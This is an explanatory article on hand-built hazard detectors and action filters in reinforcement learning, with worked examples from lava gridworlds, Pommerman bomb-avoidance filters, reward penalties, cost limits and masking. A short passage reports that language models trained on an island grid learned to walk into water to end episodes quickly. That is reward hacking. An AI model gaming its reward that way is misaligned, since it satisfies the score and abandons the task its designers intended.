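# Hand-built hazard detectors in reinforcement learning

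## What is a hand-built hazard detector?

A hand-built hazard detector is code that classifies a reinforcement learning agent's situation as safe or dangerous, using a test that people wrote. Designers add one when they already know of something that could wreck the agent or hurt someone nearby, and don't want the agent to learn about it by experience. The test may be a single comparison, such as whether a drone is flying lower than two metres, or a long calculation over a model of the surroundings. Training changes the agent's behaviour but not the detector's test.

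### How a reinforcement learning agent learns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the layout of a board or the position, speed and battery charge of a drone. This observation may be incomplete. The agent then chooses an action, the surroundings move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

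No teacher tells the agent which action was right, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability and otherwise the action with the best estimated result. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) used this method on small grid puzzles and lowered the probability to 0.05 during training, so about one move in twenty was still random late in training.

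Researchers write the whole arrangement down as a Markov decision process. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], where aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

The state at step t is sₜ, and the action is aₜ. P gives the probability of each possible next state, R is the reward, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

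The formula has no separate term for danger. It can represent lava as bad only through R, as a low reward that the agent receives after stepping on the lava. The formula also assumes that the agent sees the state. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a special case of a more general model, in which the true state is hidden and the agent gets only observations that depend on it. Robots with cameras and range sensors belong to the general case, and a detector that reads the same sensors can't detect hazards that those sensors miss.

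### The two parts of a detector

A detector is a function d(o, a) that takes an observation o and a candidate action a and returns safe or dangerous. Because it classifies the action before the agent takes it, the agent can still choose a different one. Some detectors don't take the action as an input. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), a simulated robot has to press buttons on a floor with hazards scattered across it, and a function h(s) indicates whether the robot is stepping over one. Designers can use a signal like that to compute a penalty or count contacts, but it comes only once contact has begun.

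Someone also has to define "dangerous". In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2012) follow earlier work in defining error states as those in which the run ends with damage to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. The risk of any other state is the probability that the agent, following its policy from there, ends in an error state.

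A hand-built hazard detector has two parts. The perception step turns raw observations into facts such as positions and speeds, and the hazard rule turns those facts into a verdict on whether there is a hazard. In a car, the perception step might turn a camera image into "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead", and the hazard rule might compare the 12 metres with the braking distance at the current speed. Either part can fail on its own. For example, a correct hazard rule can still miss the danger if the perception step puts the pedestrian at 40 metres.

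Pranger and Könighofer's software library keeps the two parts in separate pieces of code. For the perception step, the user writes a short function that maps each observation to the values of a few variables and drops whatever has no bearing on safety. If the observation already contains the agent's coordinates, the function only has to copy them; if the library's model of the environment is coarser than the sensors, the function has to round. The hazard rule then rests on a quantity that Pranger and Könighofer call the risk of an action:

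risk(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s, a)(s′) · p_min(s′, h − 1).

The sum runs over every state s′ to which the action may lead. The term p_min(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability, under any policy, of reaching an unsafe state from s′ in the remaining h − 1 steps. The action's risk is therefore the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action once and then behaves as safely as possible. An action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed a threshold. The library's sample code sets the horizon h to 15 steps and the threshold to 0.05, so a "safe" action can still carry up to a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.

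The designers write a model of the environment and specify which states are unsafe. Before training starts, a program uses these to calculate the risk of every state and action, so the results are only as accurate as the model. The detector is still hand-built because no one fitted its test to data.

### From hand-built to learned

People can write both parts of a detector, one part, or neither. If they write both, the detector is fully hand-built. If a trained model finds the objects and people write the rule about them, the detector is a hybrid. Hybrids are the natural choice for camera images because it is very hard to specify by hand what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

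García and Fernández use the reverse mixture. They describe each situation by a fixed list of numbers, so people choose which facts the detector uses. They then record the situations an agent passes through while it imitates a safe but mediocre controller. A new situation gets risk 0 if it is close enough to a recorded one, and risk 1 otherwise. This tests for unfamiliarity, and some unfamiliar situations are harmless. The detector belongs with the learned ones because the recorded examples determine the risk, even though people chose the distance measure.

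In the most fully learned detectors, people write neither part. Kenton and colleagues stored every state and action from the agent's training, each with a label for whether a catastrophe followed, and then fitted a small neural network to predict the label. When they tested the agent on new grids, they ran its preferred action through the network first. If the predicted probability of catastrophe was above a threshold, they blocked the action and tried the next best one. If no action passed, the episode ended. The network takes in colour values and outputs a probability, and an engineer can't read off "lava, one cell to the left" at any step in between. A person still had to decide that touching lava was the catastrophe to look for.

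### A worked example: the red cell

The grids in that experiment are small enough to show what a hand-built detector adds. Each is five cells by five, with a blue agent, one red lava cell and one green goal. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the lava, and either event ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after fifty steps with no reward. The agent's observation is a list of colour values.

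Suppose that the agent can move in four directions, that the lava is immediately to its right, and that the goal lies beyond the lava. A hand-built detector for this world takes four lines:

1. Find the blue cell.
2. Work out which cell the proposed move leads to.
3. Read the colour of that cell.
4. If it is red, return "dangerous"; otherwise return "safe".

Lines 1 to 3 are the perception step and line 4 is the hazard rule.

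Before its first step, an agent without the detector doesn't know that lava is dangerous. Red and green are different numbers in its input, and its estimates of the four moves are arbitrary. If it picks a move at random, it walks into the lava one time in four. As García and Fernández point out, a learner that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label the state as bad. That visit gives it a single example from a single grid, and it may need many more before it learns to avoid lava in other places. Kenton and colleagues found that a standard agent trained on 1,000 different grids still ended up in the lava on some new ones.

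The detector marks one of the agent's four moves as dangerous from the start, and the same four lines give the right answer in any other grid where lava is red. The agent still has to learn everything else from reward, including that green is worth reaching and that the way there leads around the lava.

An agent trained on reward alone can also learn the wrong response to a hazard. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models trained to cross an island on a grid, where an episode ends when the model reaches the goal or steps into water. The models lost one point for each step. The smaller models learned to head for the water, probably because water and goal tiles both ended the episode, and entering the water quickly lost fewer points than wandering for a long time. A rule that recognises water would have distinguished it from the goal before the first step.

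A policy can also succeed in training without detecting the hazard. In the lava world of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, the agent learns to cross a lake of red lava by a bridge, and the test version then shifts the bridge by one cell. An agent that has memorised its path may walk into the lava, while one that senses the lava can steer around it. A hand-built detector lets the agent sense the lava by checking whether the next cell is red.

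A hand-built detector works only if the hazard leaves some trace in the observation and the designers know what that trace looks like. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a grid in which the agent cannot observe the lava directly, so the four lines above would fail at line 3.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector can make two kinds of errors. It can miss a real hazard, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a safe state or action as dangerous.

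The red-cell rule misses lava of any other colour. In the grid with hidden lava, 94% of lava tiles are red, 5% blue and 1% purple, so even if the designers gave the rule that map, it would miss about 6% of them. Slippery ground causes subtler misses. Pranger and Könighofer built a grid with a cliff of lava and tiles on which the agent slides sideways with probability 0.1. A step along the edge leads to a cell that is not red, so the rule allows it, although the agent may slide into the lava. Their risk calculation catches such steps because it counts every state the action may lead to. With the threshold at 0.01 or 0.001, the calculation in effect kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava. Agents trained with it fell in only a few times, while agents trained without it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

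A detector that treats red as dangerous can also raise false alarms, for example at a red goal or a red carpet. False alarms stop the agent from making useful moves, and enough of them can make a task impossible. Kenton and colleagues may have seen this problem in their learned detector. It reduced catastrophes on new grids, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the detector solved fewer new grids than the agent without it. They suspect the detector was over-cautious and stopped some episodes that would have ended well.

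If a detector has an adjustable threshold, a more sensitive setting means fewer misses but more false alarms. The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is and how rare the hazard is. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it raises about ten false alarms for every real hazard, even if it never misses. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one, which is a reason to tolerate many false alarms.

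### Where the verdict enters the agent

Designers can connect the same detector to the agent at different points:

- **Input:** they add the verdict to what the agent observes, much as some environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* hand the agent a fact as "side information".
- **Reward:** they subtract a penalty whenever the detector reports danger.
- **Action choice:** they put an action filter between the agent and the world, which removes dangerous actions before the agent chooses or replaces a dangerous choice afterwards.
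- **Backup controller:** they let a separate, trusted controller take over in a risky state, as García and Fernández do with their baseline behaviour.

### What people call it

"Induced prior knowledge" is one phrase for building such knowledge into an agent, but it is not a settled term. It is also slightly misleading, because "induce" in machine learning usually means to infer from examples, whereas a person specifies the knowledge in a hand-built detector directly. Terminology is unsettled in the wider field too, as Myne, Leahy and Soklaski (2022) concluded in *Knowledge-Integrated Informed AI for National Security*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They collected a long list of names for methods that combine knowledge with data, including "informed machine learning" and "physics-informed AI".

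Work on hazards mostly appears under plainer names. "Domain knowledge" and "prior knowledge" refer to what the designers know, and "safety rules" to the written form of that knowledge. Other names refer to the component that acts on the detector's output. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses "safety shield" and "filter" for a mechanism that monitors the agent's chosen action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe default or the closest safe action. Bista (2026) uses "action filtering" in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and other authors use "action pruning", "masks" or "blockers".

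These names don't show whether people wrote the test for danger. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) start from the value of domain knowledge, but they get their "priors" from data. They identify actions that were consistently undesirable in earlier tasks and train a policy on them. The shield in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* is also learned, from the agent's own mistakes. Pranger and Könighofer build their shield from a model and a safety property, without training data.

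## Why not let the agent discover hazards by itself?

An agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can label it as bad. García and Fernández therefore rule out purely random exploration in dangerous tasks and want the agent to avoid such states from its earliest steps. In one of their test tasks, the agent has to keep a simulated helicopter hovering. A learner that often picks random actions may crash it constantly, and with a real helicopter the first crash could end the training. They add that a random explorer spends much of its time in situations that a good policy would never reach, and that a real robot often can't gather as much experience as it needs to learn.

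Some knowledge of the danger therefore has to come from outside the agent. García and Fernández take it from a teacher's demonstrations. Teams that train real machines often program the avoidance behavior directly. For example, a helicopter that is learning to fly can have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. A system that runs a power grid or searches for survivors after a disaster can fail in too many ways for anyone to foresee and write a rule for each.

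Designers can also let the crashes happen in a simulator, where they use up only computing time. If the simulation is accurate enough, the agent can find the hazards there by itself and apply what it has learned in the real world. That answers much of the worry about damage, but an agent that keeps dying still may not learn anything useful. Games are a good place to test this because dying in a game does no real damage.

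### Pommerman

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) presented a research version of the Nintendo game Bomberman. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board of open passages, rigid walls and wooden walls. At each step, an agent moves in one of four directions, stays put or lays a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and sends flames along its row and column. The flames destroy wooden walls, set off other bombs and kill any agent they touch, including the one that laid the bomb. In the free-for-all mode, the last survivor wins. In the team mode, agents in opposite corners play together, and each sees only the part of the board around it. A game can last 800 steps.

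The agent receives the board as a grid of numbers, along with the remaining life and blast strength of each bomb in view. A detector therefore needs almost no perception step and consists almost entirely of the hazard rule.

Wooden walls separate the agents at the start, so they have to bomb their way out before they can fight. The game gives a reward only at the end. Resnick and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), against SimpleAgent, a hand-programmed opponent that comes with the game. Neither learned to play successfully without very large batches of experience and extra rewards along the way. One reason is that laying bombs is correlated with losing, although no agent can win consistently without it. An agent can learn never to lay bombs, which keeps it from blowing itself up but also from destroying its opponents.

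### The odds of surviving one's own bomb

*On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Kartal and colleagues, 2019) calculates how often an agent that moves at random dies from its own bomb. The calculation assumes that the agent has just laid its only bomb and is still standing on it, that nothing else on the board moves, and that the agent chooses among its five remaining actions with equal probability. The agent has nine moves before the explosion, so there are 5⁹ = 1,953,125 equally likely sequences. The risk of death is the share that end in a cell the flames reach.

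A program doesn't have to list all these sequences. Let N(p, t) be the number of sequences that leave the agent in cell p after t moves. Then

N(p, t) = Σ N(q, t − 1),

where the sum has one term for every cell q and action that lead to p in a single move. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The program starts with N = 1 at the agent's own cell, applies the formula nine times, adds up N over the cells in the flames and divides by 5⁹.

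An agent that steps off a bomb can't step back onto it, so fewer two-move sequences end in the agent's starting cell. On an open floor without a bomb, 5 of the 25 possible sequences end there. With a bomb in that cell, only staying put twice does.

On a typical starting board, the risk was 0.39, 0.38, 0.46 and 0.38 for the agents in the four corners. The lowest risk is 0.16, at the centre of an empty board, but an empty board never occurs in a real game. The worst case in the paper is a corridor with wood on both sides, where the agent lays a powerful bomb at one end and the only safe cell is round the corner at the other. The agent must make the right move nine times in a row, so only one sequence of moves in 1,953,125 saves it.

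The risks add up over a game. If each bomb kills the agent with probability x, then k bombs kill it with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. Gao and colleagues consider eight bombs a fairly ordinary number for clearing a path to the opponents. At x = 0.4, the agent dies with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 0.98. It survives all eight bombs in roughly one game in sixty, and even then it has received no reward from the game for surviving, because its opponents are still alive.

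These figures describe an untrained agent that moves uniformly at random. Once training starts to change the policy, early deaths can teach the agent to stop laying bombs just as well as they can teach it to run from them. In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate SimpleAgent, which does lay bombs. They then continued with plain PPO, without a filter, extra rewards or a graded series of opponents. The agent stopped laying bombs entirely, even to break wood, and so stayed in its own quarter of the board. It won few games, and most of those because an opponent blew itself up or a teammate did the killing. The agent had discovered the hazard by itself, but it learned to avoid bombs altogether when it only needed to avoid the flames.

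### Deleting the moves that lead to certain death

Gao and colleagues' remedy is a hand-built detector connected to an action filter. It uses the rules of the game to work out which actions leave the agent no way to escape, and the agent learns by trial and error among the others. The central quantity is the safety value of a cell, which is the smallest number of steps from that cell to one that no bomb can reach. For each of the six actions, the program does the following:

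1. Work out the board and the agent's cell after the action.
2. Find the bombs whose flames will reach that cell. If there are none, the safety value is 0.
3. Otherwise, search outwards through the open passages, never entering the same cell twice, and count the steps to the nearest safe cell.
4. Among the bombs that threaten the agent, take the one that will explode soonest. Keep the action only if that bomb has more steps left than the agent needs.

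For example, suppose an agent is in a passage with a bomb that will explode four steps after the agent's next move. Moving left would put the agent three steps from a side passage, and moving right would put it six steps from the nearest way out. The program keeps the left move and deletes the right one. It tests "lay a bomb" in the same way, by placing the bomb on a copy of the board and checking whether the agent could still escape. Flames last for two steps, so the search treats a cell as deadly if the agent would arrive while it is burning, and as safe afterwards. No bomb lasts longer than ten steps, so the search never has to look many steps ahead.

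A random walker has almost no chance in the corridor. The filter allows only moves that leave the agent enough time to reach the safe cell, and in the corridor there is only one such move at each step.

Gao and colleagues say the filter never deletes the best move if the agent sees the whole board and bombs and opponents stay where they are. Neither condition holds in real games. In the team mode, the agent sees only its surroundings, and the program treats unseen cells as walls, which can make an open escape route look closed. Opponents move, and some can kick bombs along a passage. Gao and colleagues suggest handling moving opponents with a search that also tries out their possible moves.

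### Training with and without the filter

To test the filter, Gao and colleagues trained agents with PPO against opponents that never moved or attacked, so any death came from the learning side's own bombs. The agent had to bomb its way through the wood, reach the opponents and kill them within 800 steps.

Without the filter, the agent's success rate stayed at zero through 5,000 training iterations of 80 games each, or 400,000 games over five days. With the filter, PPO learned the task in both the free-for-all mode, against three opponents, and the team mode, against two. The training scheme gave small rewards for entering new cells, collecting items and blasting wood, and 0.5 for killing an opponent, so a lack of intermediate reward doesn't explain the failure without the filter.

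They then tested the trained networks against SimpleAgent, which had not appeared in either network's training. In three trials of 100 free-for-all games against three copies of SimpleAgent, the network won 43, 40 and 42 games, lost 45, 48 and 41, and drew the rest. A player no better than SimpleAgent would win about 25. In the team mode, two networks won 69, 65 and 76 games out of 100 against two SimpleAgents. These are decent results for agents trained only against motionless targets, but SimpleAgent is a flawed opponent, because a player standing diagonally next to it can block its way out and leave it to die on its own bomb.

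In the experiment, the setup failed without the filter and worked with it, but one setup isn't enough to show that PPO needs a filter to learn the game.

### Skynet's ActionFilter

The same four researchers had already taken an early version of the filter into a competition. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, describe the team of two identical networks that they entered at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They wanted to tell the agent what not to do and let it find out by trial and error what to do. Their ActionFilter has four rules:

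- Don't move to a cell that will be in flames on the next step.
- Don't move to a "doomed" cell, from which the agent could no longer escape a bomb.
- Don't lay a bomb if the distance to the teammate is less than the two agents' combined blast strength.
- Don't lay a bomb in a cell that the blast of an earlier bomb will reach.

The filter and the network together took about 3 milliseconds per move on an ordinary graphics card, and the competition allowed 100. Skynet used a simplified version of the rules that treated moving bombs as stationary. The submitted network had trained for 955 iterations of 120 games and came second among the learning agents in a field of 25 participants.

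It's hard to say how much of Skynet's placing was due to the filter, because Skynet also trained with extra rewards and against opponents of increasing difficulty. Navocado, the learning agent that beat it, came from a population of agents trained against one another (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018, *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*). Navocado also had hand-written help, since its actions relied on a path-finding program instead of single moves (Weil, Czech and colleagues, 2023, *Know your Enemy*).

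The ActionFilter's few rules were enough to make a random player very hard to kill. While training Skynet, Gao and colleagues built a practice opponent that learns nothing, lays no bombs and picks its moves at random from those the filter allows. Skynet's networks came to win about 70% of their games against motionless opponents, but their win rate against a team of these random players never reached 20%, and almost all the rest of those games were draws.

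### What later work on the game found

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024) have since trained a much stronger learning agent, apparently without an action filter, as *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* describes none. Like Gao and colleagues, they used PPO. Their agent practised first against motionless opponents, then against opponents that moved but laid no bombs, then against opponents that also laid bombs, and finally against copies of itself and the earlier opponents.

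Their way round the bomb problem was to change the reward. At each step the agent receives

r = αe + (1 − α)R, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x).

Here e is a reward for exploring, with 0.1 for each item collected and 0.005 for each bomb laid. R is the reward from the game itself, which includes −1 for dying, and x is the average number of opponents, from 0 to 2, that die in the agent's recent games. At the start x is 0, so α is 1 and only exploration counts. The agent is rewarded for laying bombs and not penalized for blowing itself up, so it dies as often as before but no longer learns from its deaths to avoid bombs. When x reaches 1, α has dropped to about 0.17, and the result of the game dominates.

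With this scheme, the agent beat the motionless opponents in 55% of games after about 5 million time steps. Gao and colleagues' agent without a filter had played 400,000 games, which must come to several million steps and probably to more than 5 million, and it never won. After 200 million further steps against the mixed population, Huynh and colleagues measured these win rates:

| Opponent | Type | Games won by Huynh and colleagues' agent |
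|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | hand-written rules | 98.85% |
| Skynet | learned, with ActionFilter | 96.23% |
| Navocado | learned, with path-finding | 88.33% |
| Neoteric, fourth in 2019 | hand-written rules | 87.69% |
| dypm | tree search | 30.00% |
| Five other agents | tree search or team communication | 1.75% to 8.89% |

An agent can learn to handle bombs by blowing itself up many times if the deaths do no real damage and the designers arrange the rewards carefully. Those conditions hold in a game. If a real helicopter crashes, the designers have to pay for the damage even if they set the agent's crash penalty to zero.

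Most of the programs at the bottom of the table plan ahead. Tree search tries out sequences of moves on a model of the game and picks the one with the best result, so the agent can find out that a move leads to an explosion before making it in the real game. Weil and colleagues note that planning agents won the NeurIPS competitions of 2018 and 2019, and that agents that learn without a model had done worse. People still supply the knowledge of the hazard, but they write it as rules of the game rather than as a test for danger.

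A planner can also help train a learning agent. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) ran 24 copies of an agent in parallel on a smaller board with two players, and let a simple planner choose the moves for one of them. That copy also trained the shared network to imitate the planner, and the other copies then explored more safely. The agents learned faster with the planner than without it, against both a motionless opponent and a rule-based one. A planner that simulated 75 continuations per move helped more than one that simulated 150, possibly because it was quicker and so supplied more examples early in training.

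*Backplay* (2018) tackled the same problem using recorded games played by an expert program. Training began near the end of a recorded game and gradually moved back towards the start. An agent that starts near the end has few bombs left to survive before a reward arrives, so k stays small in the formula 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ. The trained agent also learned to "throw" bombs at its opponents, which the expert program had never done.

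Later work on the game still uses filters. *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* (2020) blocks moves that lead straight into walls or flames, and Weil and colleagues combine a simple action filter with their learned networks. Their work also shows a limit of filters, because their search agents became passive when trained further by reinforcement learning. One version won about 90% of its games against rule-based opponents, mostly by standing still, dodging bombs and waiting for the others to make a mistake. The agents were good at staying alive, so learned avoidance of their own bombs can't be the whole reason why agents turn passive in this game. Waiting won games against careless opponents, and Weil and colleagues suspect that only intermediate rewards would make the agents more active.

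Programming a complete player is also harder than one might guess from the ActionFilter's four rules. *CATArena* (2025) had coding agents based on language models write Pommerman strategies. In the game it illustrates, two of the four players stood still from the start, one found a better spot and stopped there, and one wandered at random. The models date from 2025, and they were asked to write a full strategy rather than a detector.

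### Early protection, readable rules and reuse

A hand-built detector works before the agent has learned anything. Meisheri and colleagues showed how much this can matter by testing two agents with an action filter on and off, over about 1,000 team games per pairing. One agent had only imitated SimpleAgent. The other had also imitated SimpleAgent, then trained with reinforcement learning for 100,000 games, with the filter active in 30% of them.

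| Agent | Opponents | Games lost, filter off | Games lost, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | motionless | 15.6% | 0.9% |
| Imitation only | SimpleAgent | 41.8% | 9.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | motionless | 13.8% | 0.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | SimpleAgent | 37.9% | 7.9% |

A team can lose to motionless opponents only by blowing itself up. Reinforcement learning barely reduced those losses, from 15.6% to 13.8%, whereas the filter almost eliminated them without further training. But staying alive didn't make the agents good at the game. With the filter on, the agent that had only imitated SimpleAgent won just 27% of its games against motionless opponents and drew nearly all the rest.

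People can also read a hand-written rule and see what it will do. Meisheri and colleagues' filter is a few lines of code. It rejects a move if the next cell is in flames or within reach of a bomb that has two steps left, and then picks another direction at random. A reader can tell from those lines that the filter wouldn't save an agent in Gao and colleagues' corridor, where the agent has to start running nine steps before the explosion. However, none of these experiments measured whether readable rules helped anyone catch a mistake sooner.

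The evidence for reuse is narrower than the claim because it all comes from a single game, where flames always behave in the same way. The Skynet team open-sourced their ActionFilter, used it to build practice opponents, and proposed that others train with it and remove it once the agent has basic skills. Meisheri and colleagues applied one filter to an imitating agent, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and SimpleAgent itself, without retraining anything. Gao and colleagues used the same pruning in the free-for-all and team modes. Comparing the time left with the time needed to escape would make sense for other hazards with predictable timing, such as an approaching train, but someone would have to write a new perception step and a new model of how the danger spreads.

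## How does the detector change what the agent does and learns?

The effect of a "dangerous" verdict depends on where designers use it. If they add it to the observation, the agent behaves as before until it learns in training what the verdict means. If they use it to block actions, it protects the agent from the first step onward, but the agent never sees what the blocked actions would have led to, so it may be unsafe as soon as someone turns the blocking off.

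### As an input

To use the detector as an input, designers extend the observation o to

o′ = (o, d(o, a₁), …, d(o, aₖ)),

with one verdict, 0 or 1, for each of the k actions. The reward and the available actions stay as they were. At the start of training, the policy's weights on the new inputs are arbitrary, so a 1 beside "move right" deters the agent no more than a 0 would. The agent still has to enter the lava several times before training connects the 1 with the loss that follows.

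The benefit comes in later grids, because the signal is the same in every grid and whatever the agent learns about it in one carries over to the next. A detector used as an input also does little harm when it is wrong. If it flags red carpets as well as red lava, the agent can still learn to walk across the carpet, provided something else in the observation distinguishes the two.

If the detector judges nearby states rather than actions, the agent must also learn which actions lead to those states. In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) tell the agent which states within a few steps are unsafe and let it estimate where its actions lead by counting outcomes. Suppose it starts with one imaginary count each for "moved ahead" and "slid sideways", then sees eight moves ahead and two slides. Its estimate of the chance of sliding is (1 + 2) /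 (2 + 10) = 0.25. It uses such estimates to calculate the risk of each action, much as Pranger and Könighofer's program does from a model that the designers supply. It also calculates how uncertain each risk is, so an action it has rarely tried can count as too risky even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The method then steers the agent away from critically risky actions, so the detector's verdicts, which the agent receives as input, are ultimately used to filter its actions.

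### As a penalty

Designers can also subtract a penalty p from the reward whenever the detector reports danger:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − p · d(s, a).

The penalty keeps the agent away from a hazard only if it exceeds the reward lost by avoiding it. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through one flagged cell, which carries a penalty p, or by a detour of 20 extra steps, each with a penalty of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the detour reduces the total reward by 20 × 0.1 = 2 and the flagged cell reduces it by p, so the best policy takes the detour only if p exceeds 2. At p = 1.5, a perfectly trained robot goes through the hazard every time, and more training won't change that.

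The threshold depends on the map. A 50-step detour needs a penalty above 5, while a shortcut with three flagged cells needs only 0.67 per cell. A very large p doesn't solve this, because false alarms incur the same penalty. At p = 100, the robot would walk almost 1,000 extra steps to avoid a red carpet flagged by mistake.

Penalties can also make it worthwhile to end an episode early, as happened with the language models that headed for the water. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a pendulum and guarded against this by adding 5 to the reward at every step. This made most rewards positive, so an agent lost reward by letting the pendulum fall.

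### Why a hazard penalty is not ordinary reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designers give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ they add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Over an episode, the discounted sum of these terms is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because all the potentials in between cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking stays as it was.

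If the flagged cell in the robot example has potential −2, every other cell has potential 0, and γ is 1, the robot loses 2 when it enters the cell and gets 2 back when it leaves. Unlike a hazard penalty, which the robot never recovers, this loss is canceled, so the shortcut is as attractive as before. The early loss may still steer exploration elsewhere for a while.

Whether designers need to change the optimal policy or only speed up learning depends on the original reward. If it already penalizes the hazard enough, potential-based shaping can help the agent find the right policy sooner. If the reward leaves the hazard out, as with a delivery robot rewarded only for speed, the optimal policy itself is dangerous and the designers have to change it.

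### As a cost with a limit

A designer may not know what price to put on a collision but may know how many are tolerable. In a constrained Markov decision process, the detector's verdicts go into a separate cost signal c(s, a) = d(s, a), and the agent looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b,

where b is the limit. A common method turns this back into a penalty problem with the reward r − λc. It raises the weight λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below, so training in effect searches for the right p.

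In the detour example, each trip through the flagged cell saves 2 and adds 1 to the cost. With a limit of 0.1 and no discounting, the best policy takes the shortcut on one run in ten. The weight λ settles at 2, which makes the two routes equally good. The constraint limits only the average cost, so the robot still enters the hazard on those runs.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) group penalties and cost limits together as soft constraints. With either one, the agent learns about danger from experience, so it needs no model of the environment. But learning this way also means that the agent can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and that its safety isn't guaranteed afterwards. They consider these methods useful where unsafe actions do no major damage.

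### As an action filter

A filter settles the matter before the action reaches the world. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what happens to an unsafe action.

**Masking** removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The remaining probabilities are scaled up so that they add to 1:

π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s) for safe a, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over the safe actions a′. Pommerman's ActionFilter works on this principle.

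**Replacement** lets the agent choose any action, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. The substitute may be a random safe action or a fixed fallback such as braking.

**Projection** swaps an unsafe choice for the safe action closest to it:

a_safe = argmin dist(a, â) over all safe â.

This requires a measure of distance between actions. Numeric actions such as speeds and steering angles have one, but a discrete action such as "lay a bomb" is no closer to "move left" than to "move right".

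For example, suppose a robot chooses among four speeds and the detector flags 4 m/s as dangerous. The filters turn the same policy into different behaviour:

| Speed | Agent's policy | Masking | Replacement, random | Replacement, slowest speed | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 m/s | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 m/s | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
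| 4 m/s | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the safe speeds the same. Random replacement spreads the blocked 0.40 probability evenly among them, which encourages exploration. Projection moves all of it to the fastest safe speed, so the robot spends most of its time at the edge of what the detector allows. If the detector's limit is slightly too high, projection exposes the robot to that error more often than the other filters do.

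### What a filter does to the policy gradient

Many algorithms, including PPO, improve the policy by following a gradient of the form

∇J = E[ Ψ(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where ∇J is the direction in which the policy's parameters should change and Ψ measures how good the action turned out to be. The update makes actions with good results more likely. Each filter interferes with it differently.

The policy network computes a score zₐ for each action, and masking makes the probabilities proportional to exp(zₐ) over the allowed actions only. A blocked action's score does not appear in π_m, so the gradient with respect to it is zero. In states where the mask blocks 4 m/s, training therefore does not directly change the robot's preference for that speed. The preference can still drift, because the network uses the same weights in other states. If 4 m/s is the best speed on an open floor, the robot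 may come to favour it near people too, and the mask will keep this from showing in its behaviour.

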